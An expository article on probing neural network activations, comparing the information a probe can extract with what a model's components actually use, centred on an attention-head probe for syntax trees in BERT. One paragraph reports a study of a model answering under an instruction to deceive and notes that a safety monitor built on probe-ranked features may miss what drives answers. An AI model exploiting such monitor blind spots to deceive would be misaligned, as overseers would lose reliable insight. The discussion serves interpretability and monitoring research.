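# How close the information a probe can extract comes to what a model actually extracts

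## What does a probe measure, and why does that not say what the model uses?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to predict some property of the network's input, while the network itself stays frozen. If a probe can tell from the activations for a sentence whether the subject is singular or plural, then the activations carry information about grammatical number. Researchers can establish this without knowing how the network works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, places the method's heyday between 2016 and 2019, when researchers built a large catalogue of what the activations of language models contain.

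The catalogue did not show whether or how the models use the information it lists. A network can carry information it never uses, and a probe can score high on that information anyway. To ask how much of the available information a model extracts, we need a rough picture of the network and a measure of information that depends on what is reading it.

### Inside a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture of today's large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of several hundred to many thousand numbers for each. The representation, written R, is the vector or vectors of activations at a given layer and position. As the vector passes through the layers, each component reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *Linking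 In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes how an attention head in one layer can write information to the stream that a head in a later layer reads.

Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes weights over the tokens in the text (in models that write from left to right, only over that token and the ones before it). It then takes a weighted average of what it reads at those positions and adds the result to the stream. Each layer has several heads and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. After the last layer, a matrix called the output layer turns the final vector into one score for every item in the vocabulary. A softmax then rescales these scores into probabilities that sum to one, which are the model's prediction for the next token.

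Components add to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so what an early layer writes tends to stay there unless a later layer cancels it. Later layers may never use some of this information.

To train a probe, a researcher needs texts labeled with the attribute of interest, A. For example, Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks whether the first hidden layer of a translation model carries information about the input's language, English or French. The researcher runs the frozen model on the texts, saves R for each one, and trains a classifier to predict the probability of each value of A from R. The most common choice is a linear probe, softmax(WR + b), where training adjusts the matrix W and the vector b to maximize the probability of the correct values. The researcher then tests the probe on texts not used in training.

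What a probe learns depends on the labels it is trained on. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that if a researcher fits a truthfulness probe only on examples where the task calls for a truthful answer, "the true answer" and "the answer the task prescribes" always have the same labels, so the researcher cannot tell from the data which of the two the probe has learned.

### Scoring a probe in bits

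Many papers report a probe's accuracy. For comparing what a probe gets with what a model gets, information is the better currency, and it starts from entropy, the average surprise at learning a value:

H(A) = Σ p(a) log₂ (1/p(a))

A fair yes/no attribute has an entropy of exactly one bit. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) The conditional entropy H(A | R) is the average surprise that remains for someone who has seen R and draws the best possible conclusions from it. The mutual information is the difference between the two:

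I(R; A) = H(A) − H(A | R)

Suppose the attribute A is equally likely to be yes or no, and R contains a report of it that is right nine times in ten, whichever the true value. If the report is "yes", the probability of yes is 0.9 and the probability of no is 0.1. The remaining uncertainty is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.469 bits, so R carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about A, a little over half of the one bit needed to determine it.

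In practice, experimenters don't know the true conditional probabilities. They have only the probe's, q(a | r), and can average log₂(1/q) over the test examples to get the cross-entropy. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) show in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the cross-entropy equals H(A | R) plus a penalty for the distance between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. The penalty is never negative, so, sampling error aside, H(A) minus the cross-entropy cannot overstate the mutual information.

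The penalty can be large even when accuracy is as high as the data allow. Suppose a second reader of the same nine-in-ten report always assigns probability 0.99 to whatever the report indicates. This reader is right as often as the first, but its cross-entropy is 0.677 bits, so the information estimate drops from 0.531 bits to 0.323. At a confidence of 0.999, the estimate drops to 0.002. *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Choi, Jung and Watanabe, 2023) proves that accuracy only loosely bounds the information estimate, but finds accuracy a serviceable substitute in ordinary use.

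### Why the total says little about the model

Mutual information allows the reader of R unlimited skill, and this turns out to be a serious drawback. The data-processing inequality states that no computation on R can add information about A. For any function c,

I(R; A) ≥ I(c(R); A)

Pimentel and colleagues applied this to language models in 2020 and showed that R contains exactly as much information about A as the sentence S does, provided that no two sentences produce the same R. The model computes R from S, so R cannot contain more about A than S does. If no two sentences share an R, some function, however complicated, recovers S from R, so by the same inequality S cannot contain more about A than R does. The condition is mild because there are only countably many sentences but a continuum of vectors, so exact collisions have probability zero. The proof sets aside the finite precision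 of computer arithmetic.

A sentence's representation therefore contains as much information about the sentence's syntax as the sentence itself. The proof holds even for a network with random weights, provided different sentences get different representations. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example. If every distinct sentence is assigned its own integer, that integer has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representation of the sentence, even though it would be a poor input for tagging parts of speech.

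Pimentel and colleagues found a gap between the theory and their own measurements. They trained deep probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, fitting fifty for each estimate and keeping the best on validation data. In English, the tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits. The probe on BERT's vectors left 0.23 bits of that unexplained, against 0.39 for a probe on fastText, which assigns each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In Basque the order flipped, with 0.36 bits left for BERT and 0.29 for fastText. But BERT's vectors can't contain less total information about the tags than fastText's, because a BERT vector determines the word and the word determines the fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the Basque result to the difficulty of learning the right function from a finite training set. So even these probes, which they built to be as powerful as possible,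 partly measured how hard the information was to extract.

### V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made that difficulty part of the definition. First fix a family V of allowed readouts: functions f that take R and return probabilities for the values of A. Then let the reader use the best member of the family, and no other function:

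H_V(A | R) = inf over f in V of E[ log₂ (1/f[R](A)) ]

I_V(R → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | R)

Here "inf" is the lowest value that members of V can approach, E is the average over the data, and H_V(A) is the same quantity computed without R. Xu and colleagues also require V to contain functions that ignore R, so I_V is never negative. If V contains every function, I_V is the mutual information.

A small example shows how much mutual information and V-information can differ. Let R be two independent fair coin flips, and let A be whether they match. The mutual information is one bit because the flips determine A. The V-information for a linear readout is zero because neither flip alone helps predict A, and no weighted sum of the two separates matches from mismatches. The best linear readout therefore gives each answer a probability of one half every time. A network with one hidden layer can extract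 the full bit. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the plain text but almost none that a reader without the key can use.

In Xu and colleagues' example, decryption raises I_V. Computation can therefore create V-information, which means that V-information does not obey the data-processing inequality. This fits what people find when they probe a network layer by layer. Choi and colleagues trained linear probes to identify spoken words from the 24 layers of a speech model. Their estimate of mutual information peaked in the middle layers, although the true mutual information can only fall with depth. When they trained the rest of the network along with the classifier, the estimates were higher. They treat the linear probe's shortfall as an error in estimating mutual information. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, the linear probe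 estimates a different quantity, the information that a linear readout can extract, so the shortfall need not be an error.

more useful, because a model's own components are restricted readers too.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that training a probe estimates V-information. The probe's architecture fixes the function family V, and training searches V for the function with the lowest cross-entropy. That function's cross-entropy on fresh data estimates H_V(A | R). Subtracting this estimate from H_V(A), which for most probes is the entropy of the label frequencies, gives an estimate of I_V in bits. Xu and colleagues prove error bounds for such estimates from samples. The bounds typically shrink with the square root of the number of examples and widen as the family gets richer.

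Much of the early debate over simple and complex probes can be read as a disagreement about which V to use. Some researchers wanted simple probes because a powerful probe might learn the task itself, and its accuracy would then be wrongly credited to the representation. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) checks for this with a control task that randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their tags. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, while a probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity, and they favour the linear probe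 because its selectivity is higher (26.0 points against 4.5). Pimentel and colleagues replied in 2020 that the better-scoring probe always gives the tighter bound on mutual information, and that memorising words is a legitimate part of knowing a language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) accounts for a probe's complexity by counting the bits needed to transmit the probe together with the labels. Control tasks are still in use, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies them to probes on current open models. But selectivity concerns the probe's capacity, and whatever capacity is chosen, the measurement leaves out the model's own weights.

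### What could be extracted, and what is

A probe reads R through the best weights the experimenter can find, which may not be the weights the model uses. Suppose the earlier report that is right nine times in ten sits in a single coordinate of the final vector, just before the output layer. A linear probe scores 0.531 bits. If the output layer gives that coordinate zero weight, the report doesn't affect the model's prediction, so the model extracts nothing from it. If the output layer weights the coordinate as the probe does, the model can extract all 0.531 bits, and with a smaller weight it may extract an amount in between. The probe scores 0.531 bits in all these cases because its score doesn't depend on any weights downstream of R.

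Yetman makes the same distinction in philosophical terms, between carrying information, being able to exploit it, and behaving as one does because of it. A street map of Toronto carries information about the ink the printer had in stock, but nobody uses that information to choose a route through the city. A small probe's success is decent evidence that a large network could exploit the information, just as a child's success in following the clues in a scavenger hunt suggests that an adult could follow them too. It doesn't show that the network's behavior depends on the information.

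*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposes choosing V to suit the model by building the probe exactly like one of the network's components. The probe's V-information is then the extractable information, the most that component could get from R with any weights. The extracted information is what the component or model gets with the weights it has, and the gap is the difference between the two. A given model may extract all, some or none of what the probe finds.

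The size of the gap matters when a truthfulness probe is used as evidence of what drives a model's answers. In the preprint *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down such a probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B into finer features and deleted some of them while the model answered true/false questions under an instruction to deceive. Deleting features that ranked high for the probe alone flipped about 6% of the answers, while deleting features that also ranked high for their effect on the output flipped 13% to 27%. The contrast narrowed to 8.5% against 12% on held-out statements, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. Still, a safety monitor that relies on the features ranked highest for the probe could be tracking a part of the network that has little to do with the answer.

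## What ceiling did the original study find, and what did it leave open?

Pimentel and colleagues published the architectural bottleneck principle in December 2022. They applied it to one component, the attention head, and one attribute, a sentence's syntax tree. The models they probed were BERT, which fills in masked words using the text on both sides, and two of its relatives, RoBERTa and ALBERT. None of these is a current model, so the numbers are of historical interest. But the study measured the ceiling in bits and took a first, rough look at how far BERT's trained heads fall below it.

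### Why a probe should copy the component

Pimentel and colleagues sort earlier advice on probe design into three principles. The linearity principle comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), who argue that a probe should be linear because a network's purpose is to make information linearly separable for its final layer. The other two come from the dispute over whether probes should be complex or simple. Under the maximum information principle, a probe should be as complex as necessary to extract all the information R contains. Under the easy-extraction principle, it should be as simple as possible while still performing well.

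None of this advice quite fits the question of what information a model could use. Layers before the last need not store information in linear form, because other components process it first. The total amount of information doesn't help answer the question, since R contains as much about the tree as the sentence does. Measuring ease of extraction still requires choosing what will extract the information.

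The architectural bottleneck principle gives the probe the same architecture as the model component it stands in for. Whatever its weights, a component cannot compute a function that its architecture rules out, so V should be exactly the set of functions that the architecture allows. If the component is a linear final layer followed by a softmax, the matching probe is linear, and the linearity principle follows as a special case. If the component is expressive enough to extract all the information, the result agrees with the maximum information principle. The component's fixed size also limits the probe's capacity, so the probe needs no separate penalty on complexity.

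Pimentel and colleagues chose attention heads because only a head reads several positions at once, so a head must be the first component to detect any relation between two words. They describe their method as an ablation in reverse. An ablation removes a component and measures the effect on the whole model's performance, whereas their method freezes everything up to the component and measures how well the component could perform one task.

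### The attentional probe, step by step

A dependency tree links every word of a sentence to one parent. In "dogs chase cats", the parent of "dogs" and of "cats" is "chase", and "chase" hangs from an artificial root. (Linguists call the parent a "head", which has nothing to do with attention heads.)

To compute its weights, an attention head multiplies the words' vectors by a key matrix K and a query matrix Q and compares the results pair by pair:

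α_ij = (K r_i)ᵀ (Q r_j)

w_ij = exp(α_ij) / Σ_j′ exp(α_ij′)

The first line gives a score to each pair of words i and j. The second turns the scores in each row into weights that sum to one.

The attentional probe applies the same two lines to the frozen R, but with new matrices K and Q. They have the same shape as the model's own and start from random values. The probe also receives one extra vector that stands for the root. It then uses the weights to give every possible tree a probability:

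q(a | R) = Π w_ij / Σ_a′ Π w_ij

The numerator is a product over the links in tree a. The denominator sums the corresponding product for every tree a′ the sentence could have. Training adjusts K and Q to raise the probability of the trees human annotators assigned, and V is the set of all distributions that some choice of K and Q can produce.

Suppose training on many sentences has led to these weights for "dogs chase cats". Each row shows how one word divides its weight among candidate parents. (The published equations do not specify whether i or j is the parent. This example takes j.)

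| Word | root | dogs | chase | cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| chase | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| cats | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The correct tree has the product 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.294. The weight a word gives to itself doesn't affect any tree's product, because no tree links a word to itself.

The next step is to add up the products of all possible trees. *Please Mind the Root* (2020) stresses that only one word of a dependency tree may hang from the root, which leaves nine possible trees for three words. Three of them have "chase" at the root. One is the correct tree, with a product of 0.294. In the other two, either "cats" hangs from "dogs" or "dogs" hangs from "cats", and each has a product of 0.042, so the three add up to 0.378. The three trees with "dogs" at the root add up to 0.017, and the three with "cats" at the root add up to 0.010, which brings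 the total to 0.405. The correct tree therefore has a probability of 0.294 / 0.405 = 0.726, which is a surprisal of 0.46 bits.

Listing trees soon becomes impossible. A sentence of n words has n^(n−1) of them, which for 15 words is about 29 quadrillion. The matrix-tree theorem avoids the list, because the sum equals the determinant of a matrix with only n rows and columns. Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *Efficient Computation of Expectations under Spanning Tree Distributions*, give the version for trees with a single word at the root. The columns stand for the words. The first row holds the weight that each word gives to the root. In the later rows, the diagonal entry is the total weight that a word gives to parents other than the root and itself, and each remaining entry is minus the weight that the column's word gives to the row's word. For the example, the matrix is:

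| | dogs | chase | cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| root weights | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| chase | −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| cats | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

Expanding the determinant along the first row gives 0.017 + 0.378 + 0.010 = 0.405, the same three subtotals as before. The first term is 0.1 × (0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.1), where the subtraction removes the impossible case in which "chase" and "cats" are each other's parent. The number of operations grows only with the cube of the sentence's length, so a computer can do the calculation for every sentence at every training step.

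The average surprisal of the correct trees on test sentences estimates H_V(A | R). Pimentel and colleagues estimated H_V(A) by training the same kind of probe on vectors that encode only word positions. This probe can learn word-order patterns without seeing the words, such as that English subjects tend to come before their verbs. The V-information is H_V(A) − H_V(A | R), the drop in average surprisal when the probe receives R instead.

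### A ceiling of about 28 bits

The English, Basque, Turkish and Tamil sentences came from Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts annotated with dependency trees. Pimentel and colleagues predicted only the shape of each tree, not the labels on its links (subject, object and so on). They probed each layer of multilingual BERT in all four languages, and of RoBERTa and ALBERT in English. For comparison, they also probed an untrained model with BERT's architecture.

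They also needed an estimate of the total. For that they used a stronger parser, which passes the vectors through small feed-forward networks before it compares them, and tried 50 random configurations. Its best result for English was 31.2 bits per sentence. Dividing the extractable information by this total gives what they call the V-coefficient:

C_V = I_V(R → A) / I(R; A)

| Model (English) | Best layer | Extractable information, bits per sentence | V-coefficient |
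|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |

So one attention head with the right weights could recover most of a sentence's tree. For BERT, the shortfall is 3.2 bits on an average English sentence of 15 words, or about 0.2 bits per word. The pattern was similar in the other languages, although the Turkish total was only about 15 bits, probably because the Turkish sentences were the shortest, averaging ten words.

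The percentages are less certain than the figures in bits because their denominator, 31.2, is the score of a trained network. A better parser might raise that score and so lower all three coefficients. Each kind of probe also has its own positions-only baseline. A head-shaped probe that learns word order poorly has a higher H_V(A), which makes its measured gain larger. Neither point undermines the broad finding that a head could extract a great deal.

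The probe could extract far less from the untrained network, although the total information is the same. BERT's training changed how much of that information a head could extract.

The best support for the principle comes from a small change to the probe. Hewitt and Manning's older structural probe uses a single matrix where an attention head has two. Pimentel and colleagues imitated it by tying K and Q together, which gives "dogs" and "chase" the same score in both directions, so information about which word is the parent has to come from the root. In English, the best tied probe extracted 23 bits and the probe with separate matrices extracted 28, so using the tied probe as a stand-in would have put the ceiling five bits too low.

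### BERT's trained heads against the ceiling

Pimentel and colleagues then replaced the probe with BERT's own attention weights, computed with its trained K and Q. They scored the resulting trees by unlabeled attachment score (UAS), the share of words assigned the right parent. No head's weights strongly resembled syntax trees in any of the four languages. In an appendix, they conclude that a head's potential is "far above what each individual head actually extracts". In the main text, they are more cautious and leave open whether the models use the syntax available to them.

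The paper incorrectly describes BERT as having eight attention heads, and its plots rank the heads in each layer from 1 to 8. The standard-sized BERT and the multilingual version both have twelve heads in each of their twelve layers. If the plots cover only eight heads per layer, they omit a third of the heads.

Other researchers examined all 144 heads and reached much the same result. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, predicted a link between each word and the word it attends to most. The best single head scored 34.5 UAS on English newspaper text, against 26.3 for always choosing the next word as the parent. Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, tested multilingual BERT in 18 languages with a more lenient score that ignores the direction of links. In English the best head scored 47,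 against 36 for linking neighbouring words. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, examined the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which have 384 heads each. They found no head that built whole trees much better than a trivial baseline, even though they supplied the root word to their method.

Ravishankar and colleagues also fine-tuned the multilingual BERT as part of a parser, which bears more directly on the ceiling. The best English head rose from 47 to 71, and it still reached 65 when they updated only the key and query matrices and the parser on top. Heads of this shape can evidently come much closer to representing a parse tree when the model is trained to parse. The scores are inflated because they come from the same sentences used for fine-tuning. The effect also varied by language, and the best head in Turkish stayed at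 55.

### Why poor trees do not mean unused syntax

The gap between the probe and the trained heads can't be calculated, because the ceiling is in bits and Pimentel and colleagues scored the trained heads only in attachment accuracy. In the three-word example, suppose each word's correct parent gets 0.4 and each other candidate gets 0.2. The correct tree is still the most probable one, so the attachment score is still 100%. But the tree's probability falls from 0.726 to 0.333, and its surprisal rises from 0.46 to 1.58 bits. A perfect attachment score is compatible with very different amounts of information, so it can't be subtracted from 28.0 bits.

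The probe's formula also can't give a value in bits for a trained head without further choices. BERT has no root vector, so Pimentel and colleagues set the weight between each word and the root to zero. The product of the weights in every complete tree is then also zero, so the formula assigns no probabilities.

Their plots compare the probe with the heads on attachment accuracy alone. One objection to this comparison is that BERT may divide the work of parsing among its heads. Clark and colleagues found heads that do badly on whole trees but very well on one relation. One head links direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for the best guess based on a fixed distance between the two words. Another links determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7%. Htut and colleagues found similar specialists in the larger models, and *LLMs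 as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) cites more in language and translation models. However, according to *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (2020), several heads can share one relation, and several can duplicate each other.

Clark and colleagues trained a classifier on the attention weights of all 144 heads, with two adjustable numbers per head, to measure how much syntax the heads jointly encode. It reached 61 UAS, against 34.5 for the best single head. A version that was also given the words reached 77, but part of that must come from the words themselves, since a network given only the words and the distances between them reached 58. Even the score of 61 is little evidence of what BERT uses, because Clark and colleagues chose how to combine the heads. Their classifier is another probe, with attention weights as its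 input, and BERT's later layers may combine the heads quite differently or not at all.

A head can also use syntax without producing anything like a tree. In Clark and colleagues' direct-object head, objects attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to a separator token at the end of the text. They think the head attends to the separator when its function doesn't apply to a word. If so, the head uses syntax for the words its function covers but still gets most parents wrong, because every word counts toward the attachment score. A head can also follow a different convention from the standard annotation. One head treats the 's in a possessive as the dependent word, where the standard annotation chooses its neighbour. Attention weights also leave out the content that a head copies from the words it attends to. If earlier heads have written syntactic information into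 those words' vectors, a head can pass it on even when its own attention pattern has no clear structure.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that a model depends heavily on attention heads because their weights match a syntactic relation. In the preprint *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) study four heads in the small version of GPT-2 (2019) that usually attend from a verb to its subject. They gave the model beginnings such as "The woman by the window is" and compared a continuation that suits the woman ("amused") with one that suits the window ("dusty"). On their scale, 1 means that the model behaves as if the subject were the only noun, and 0 as if the other noun were. The untouched model scored 0.94. Forcing all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun lowered the score to 0.72, so the model still favoured the true subject.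 The four heads didn't stand out reliably from random sets of four on this measure, although they did, narrowly, on a second measure that takes in every possible next word. The materials were 48 English sentences of one type. In this test, most of the model's preference survived the change to these heads, even though their weights normally match the syntactic relation very closely, perhaps because other parts of the model also carry the information.

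### A bound of unknown tightness

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much information a model actually extracts, which they consider the more interesting question. Their method gives an upper bound on that amount, and they write that "quantifying how tight (or loose) this upperbound is remains future work."

They also describe the amount a model could extract as "strictly larger" than the amount it does extract. It should read "at least as large". V includes the function that a head computes with its trained weights, so the best member of V does at least as well as the trained head. But that function may itself be the best member, in which case the gap is zero. "Strictly larger" rules this out, though whether there is a gap is part of what the future work is supposed to find out.

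As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a measurement with the attentional probe on a current decoder-only model, the kind that writes text from left to right. The method would need some changes because in such a model "dogs" cannot give any weight to "chase", which comes later. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) deals with the same restriction when scoring the trained heads of left-to-right models, where each pair of words has one attention link instead of two. A probe faithful to this restriction would have to score each pair from the later word, whichever of the two is the parent.

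The closest recent work is on models that read images. *Detached Skip-Links and R-Probe* (2026) describes a probe built mainly from the first quarter of the layers of a language model such as LLaMA-3.1-8B. The probe tries to reconstruct the image from the vectors the language model would receive, which tests whether such a model could extract the visual detail. Like the original study, it builds the probe from parts of the model that reads the vectors. But it copies a stack of layers, starts from their trained weights, and outputs pixels, so it gives no ceiling in bits for any single component.

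## Is the measured number really an upper bound, and on what?

Pimentel and colleagues present their probe's score as an upper bound on what a model extracts. The ceiling, as exactly defined, is an upper bound for one component, one attribute and one dataset. But a trained probe's score usually lies below that ceiling, so a component could in principle score higher than the probe.

### When the bound holds by definition

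Write f₀ for the function a component computes with the weights it has, together with a rule that turns its output into probabilities for the values of A. Its average surprisal on the data is

L(f₀) = E[ log₂ (1/f₀[R](A)) ]

Since f₀ is a member of V, L(f₀) can't be lower than H_V(A | R). Researchers disagree about how to define extracted information, but if we score f₀ the way we score the probe, the gap is

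gap = [H_V(A) − H_V(A | R)] − [H_V(A) − L(f₀)] = L(f₀) − H_V(A | R) ≥ 0

The baseline H_V(A) cancels, which is convenient because for syntax trees it is hard to estimate.

The proof only works if f₀ belongs to V, and the decoding rule can break this condition. If a researcher multiplies a trained head's scores by a constant before the softmax, the result is still in V, because multiplying K by that constant does the same thing. But if she trains a small network to read trees off the head's attention weights, the head and network together may compute something no single head can, and may exceed the upper bound. BERT's own heads are not quite in V, because they have no root vector and they add bias vectors to their keys and queries, which the probe's published formula leaves out. Giving the heads the probe's root vector and giving the probe biases would put both in the same family.

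For the bound to hold, the loss has to match too. The member of V with the lowest surprisal may not be the most accurate. In Choi and colleagues' speech experiments, retraining the later layers gave higher information estimates than a linear probe did, but slightly lower accuracy in the early layers. So the attachment score of a probe trained on surprisal doesn't cap the attachment score of a trained head, even in theory. The highest attachment score that any member of V can reach would cap it, as Pimentel and colleagues mention.

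### A trained probe usually falls short of the ceiling

In an appendix, Pimentel and colleagues split the loss they measure on test data into four parts:

test loss = H(A | R) + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃

ε₁ is the information lost by restricting the readout to V. ε₂ is the further information lost by failing to find the best member of V, and it is never negative. ε₃ is sampling error from the test set and averages to zero. When the baseline is known, as it nearly is for an attribute with two or three values, the measured score is therefore too low by ε₂ on average. Because the score underestimates an upper bound, it may not be an upper bound itself.

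Imperfect optimisation is one source of ε₂. A linear probe with a softmax has a convex loss, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum above the global one. The attentional probe doesn't have this guarantee because it multiplies its two matrices together. But if a linear boundary separates the two values of A perfectly, scaling up the weights always lowers the loss, so even a linear probe can only approach the minimum. For a balanced yes/no attribute that is linearly separable with margin d, Choi and colleagues show that the gap between the probe's loss and the minimum is at most e^(−d) nats. With a margin of 3, that is about 0.05 nats, or 0.07 bits.

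The other main source of error is a shortage of training data, which lets a probe with many weights fit accidents of its sample. Pimentel and colleagues used the usual remedies, randomly switching off 20% of the probe's inputs during training and stopping once ten checks in a row had brought no improvement. These guard against overfitting, but they can also keep the probe from reaching the best weights.

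The shortfall can be large. Ghorbani (2026), in the preprint *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, studied a model that turns a text prompt into human movement by refining a noisy motion step by step. At every step the model has an estimate of the finished motion. Ghorbani tried to predict, a fifth of the way through, how well balanced the finished motion would be. Balance computed directly from the model's estimate, with only a simple calibration to fit, predicted 78% of the variance. A tuned probe on one layer's activations predicted 62% when it had 25 training prompts, 77% with 50 and 86% with 200. The layer was the same throughout. With 25 prompts, the supposed ceiling would have been lower than what the model's own estimate already showed. (The balance formula isn't a member of the probe's family, so this doesn't contradict the definition. It does show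 how far a trained probe can fall short.)

For trees, the positions-only baseline adds an error in the opposite direction, because its probe has its own ε₂, which inflates the information estimate. The estimate is one overestimate minus another, so the 28.0 bits for BERT could be above or below the true ceiling.

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, estimated mutual information by the same kind of subtraction. They fitted one model to German or English text alone, fitted another that was also given a related text, and took the difference between the losses. The estimate was 54.7 bits for translation pairs and −2.6 bits for shuffled pairs, where the true value was close to zero. The data and models differ from Pimentel and colleagues', but an error of that size would be almost as large as the 3.2-bit gap between BERT's measured ceiling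 and the estimated total.

We can measure the gap itself as the component's test loss minus the probe's, because the baseline cancels. The probe's loss is too high on average, so the measured gap is too small on average. Apart from test-set error, then, a measured gap is a lower bound on the true one. This follows directly from the definitions, though it doesn't seem to appear in published work on probes. Bad probe training can explain a small measured gap but not a large one. A negative gap means that the probe's training failed or that the component was never in V.

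An easy safeguard is to start one training run from the component's own weights and keep those weights if no others do better on validation data. Ghorbani uses a similar fallback to measure how much a layer adds to the model's estimate. The combined readout is allowed to revert to the estimate alone, so the extra inputs can't lower the score just because they are harder to fit.

A true upper bound on the ceiling would have to come from the training data. The best member of V for a particular sample fits that sample at least as well as the best member for the whole population, so on average the lowest achievable training loss is below H_V(A | R), while the held-out loss is above it. If the baseline is known, the ceiling therefore lies between the test score and the training score on average. This works only if training finds the actual minimum, which is realistic for a linear probe without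 weight penalties but not for the attentional probe. For a rich family, the range may also be too wide to be useful. A network big enough to memorise its training labels gets a training score of one full bit on a random yes/no label, even though R contains no information about that label.

### What a finite sample can guarantee

Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the V-information computed on a sample of N examples differs from the true value by no more than

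4 𝓡_N + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

Here 𝓡_N, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family can fit random noise on N examples, and B is the largest log-probability, in absolute value, that any member can assign. The guarantee is weak at ordinary sample sizes. Suppose A is a yes/no attribute, no member of V ever assigns a probability below 1%, and there are 10,000 examples. For 95% confidence, the second term alone is 0.25 nats, or 0.36 bits, while the attribute carries at most one bit. A million examples would reduce the term to 0.036 bits. Actual errors are usually much smaller than this worst-case bound, but the formula does not give their size.

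Scoring a single fixed readout is much easier. McAllester and Stratos give the standard interval for its cross-entropy, which is ±0.09 bits on the same 10,000 examples, so we can measure L(f₀) fairly precisely. Most of the uncertainty about the gap comes from searching for the best member of V.

The limits are more severe for mutual information. McAllester and Stratos consider methods whose lower bound on mutual information is correct 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. They prove that, with probability at least 96%, such a method returns at most 2 ln N + 5 nats from N samples, which is 27 bits for 1,000 samples and 34 bits for 10,000.

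The reason resembles the birthday paradox. If N draws contain no repeats, the pool they came from might hold a modest multiple of N² items or vastly more, and the sample looks the same either way. A method that is safe for every distribution has to allow for the smaller pool, whose entropy is only about 2 ln N nats plus a constant. The same limit applies to mutual information, which can't exceed entropy.

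This limit matters for syntax trees, which rarely repeat in longer sentences, but not for an attribute like grammatical number, where a few hundred examples are enough to estimate the entropy accurately. The 31.2 bits that Pimentel and colleagues use as the total for English is a reasonable estimate from a strong parser, but a thousand sentences could not certify it without assumptions about the distribution. V-information avoids this limit because it compares the losses of readouts from a stated family, and a rare pattern that no member of the family can use doesn't affect it.

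### One component is not the whole model

Even if we knew the exact ceiling for one component, the whole model could extract more from R, because other components read R too, and later ones can work on what earlier ones have computed.

Let x and y be the two fair coin flips from before, each 0 or 1, and let A be whether they match. A linear output layer can't extract anything about A from x and y. Now suppose a feed-forward block before the output layer writes a third number, z, to the residual stream, where z is 1 if both flips are 1 and 0 otherwise.

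| x | y | z | x + y − 2z | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |

The output layer can now extract the full bit from the weighted sum in the fourth column. The mutual information between the stream and A is one bit both before and after the block, but the V-information for a linear readout rises from zero to one bit. A probe that copied the output layer and read the original R would have given an upper bound of zero for a model that always answers correctly.

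Adding up the ceilings of separate readers doesn't reliably give their combined ceiling. A linear readout gets nothing from x and y, 0.31 bits from z alone, and one bit from all three together, so the sum is too low. The sum can also be too high if two readers extract the same information.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, consider this kind of growth a flaw in probes, because a measure of information should obey the data-processing inequality. They compress groups of activations into a small set of discrete codes and estimate mutual information from how often the codes occur together. This avoids a supervised readout, but the estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the number of codes, and the compression discards information, so they only compare values within an experiment and don't interpret their absolute size. The codes also don't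 reflect what any particular component can compute. For a ceiling in bits, the growth of V-information affects the choice of which part of the model to bound, but it isn't a flaw in probes.

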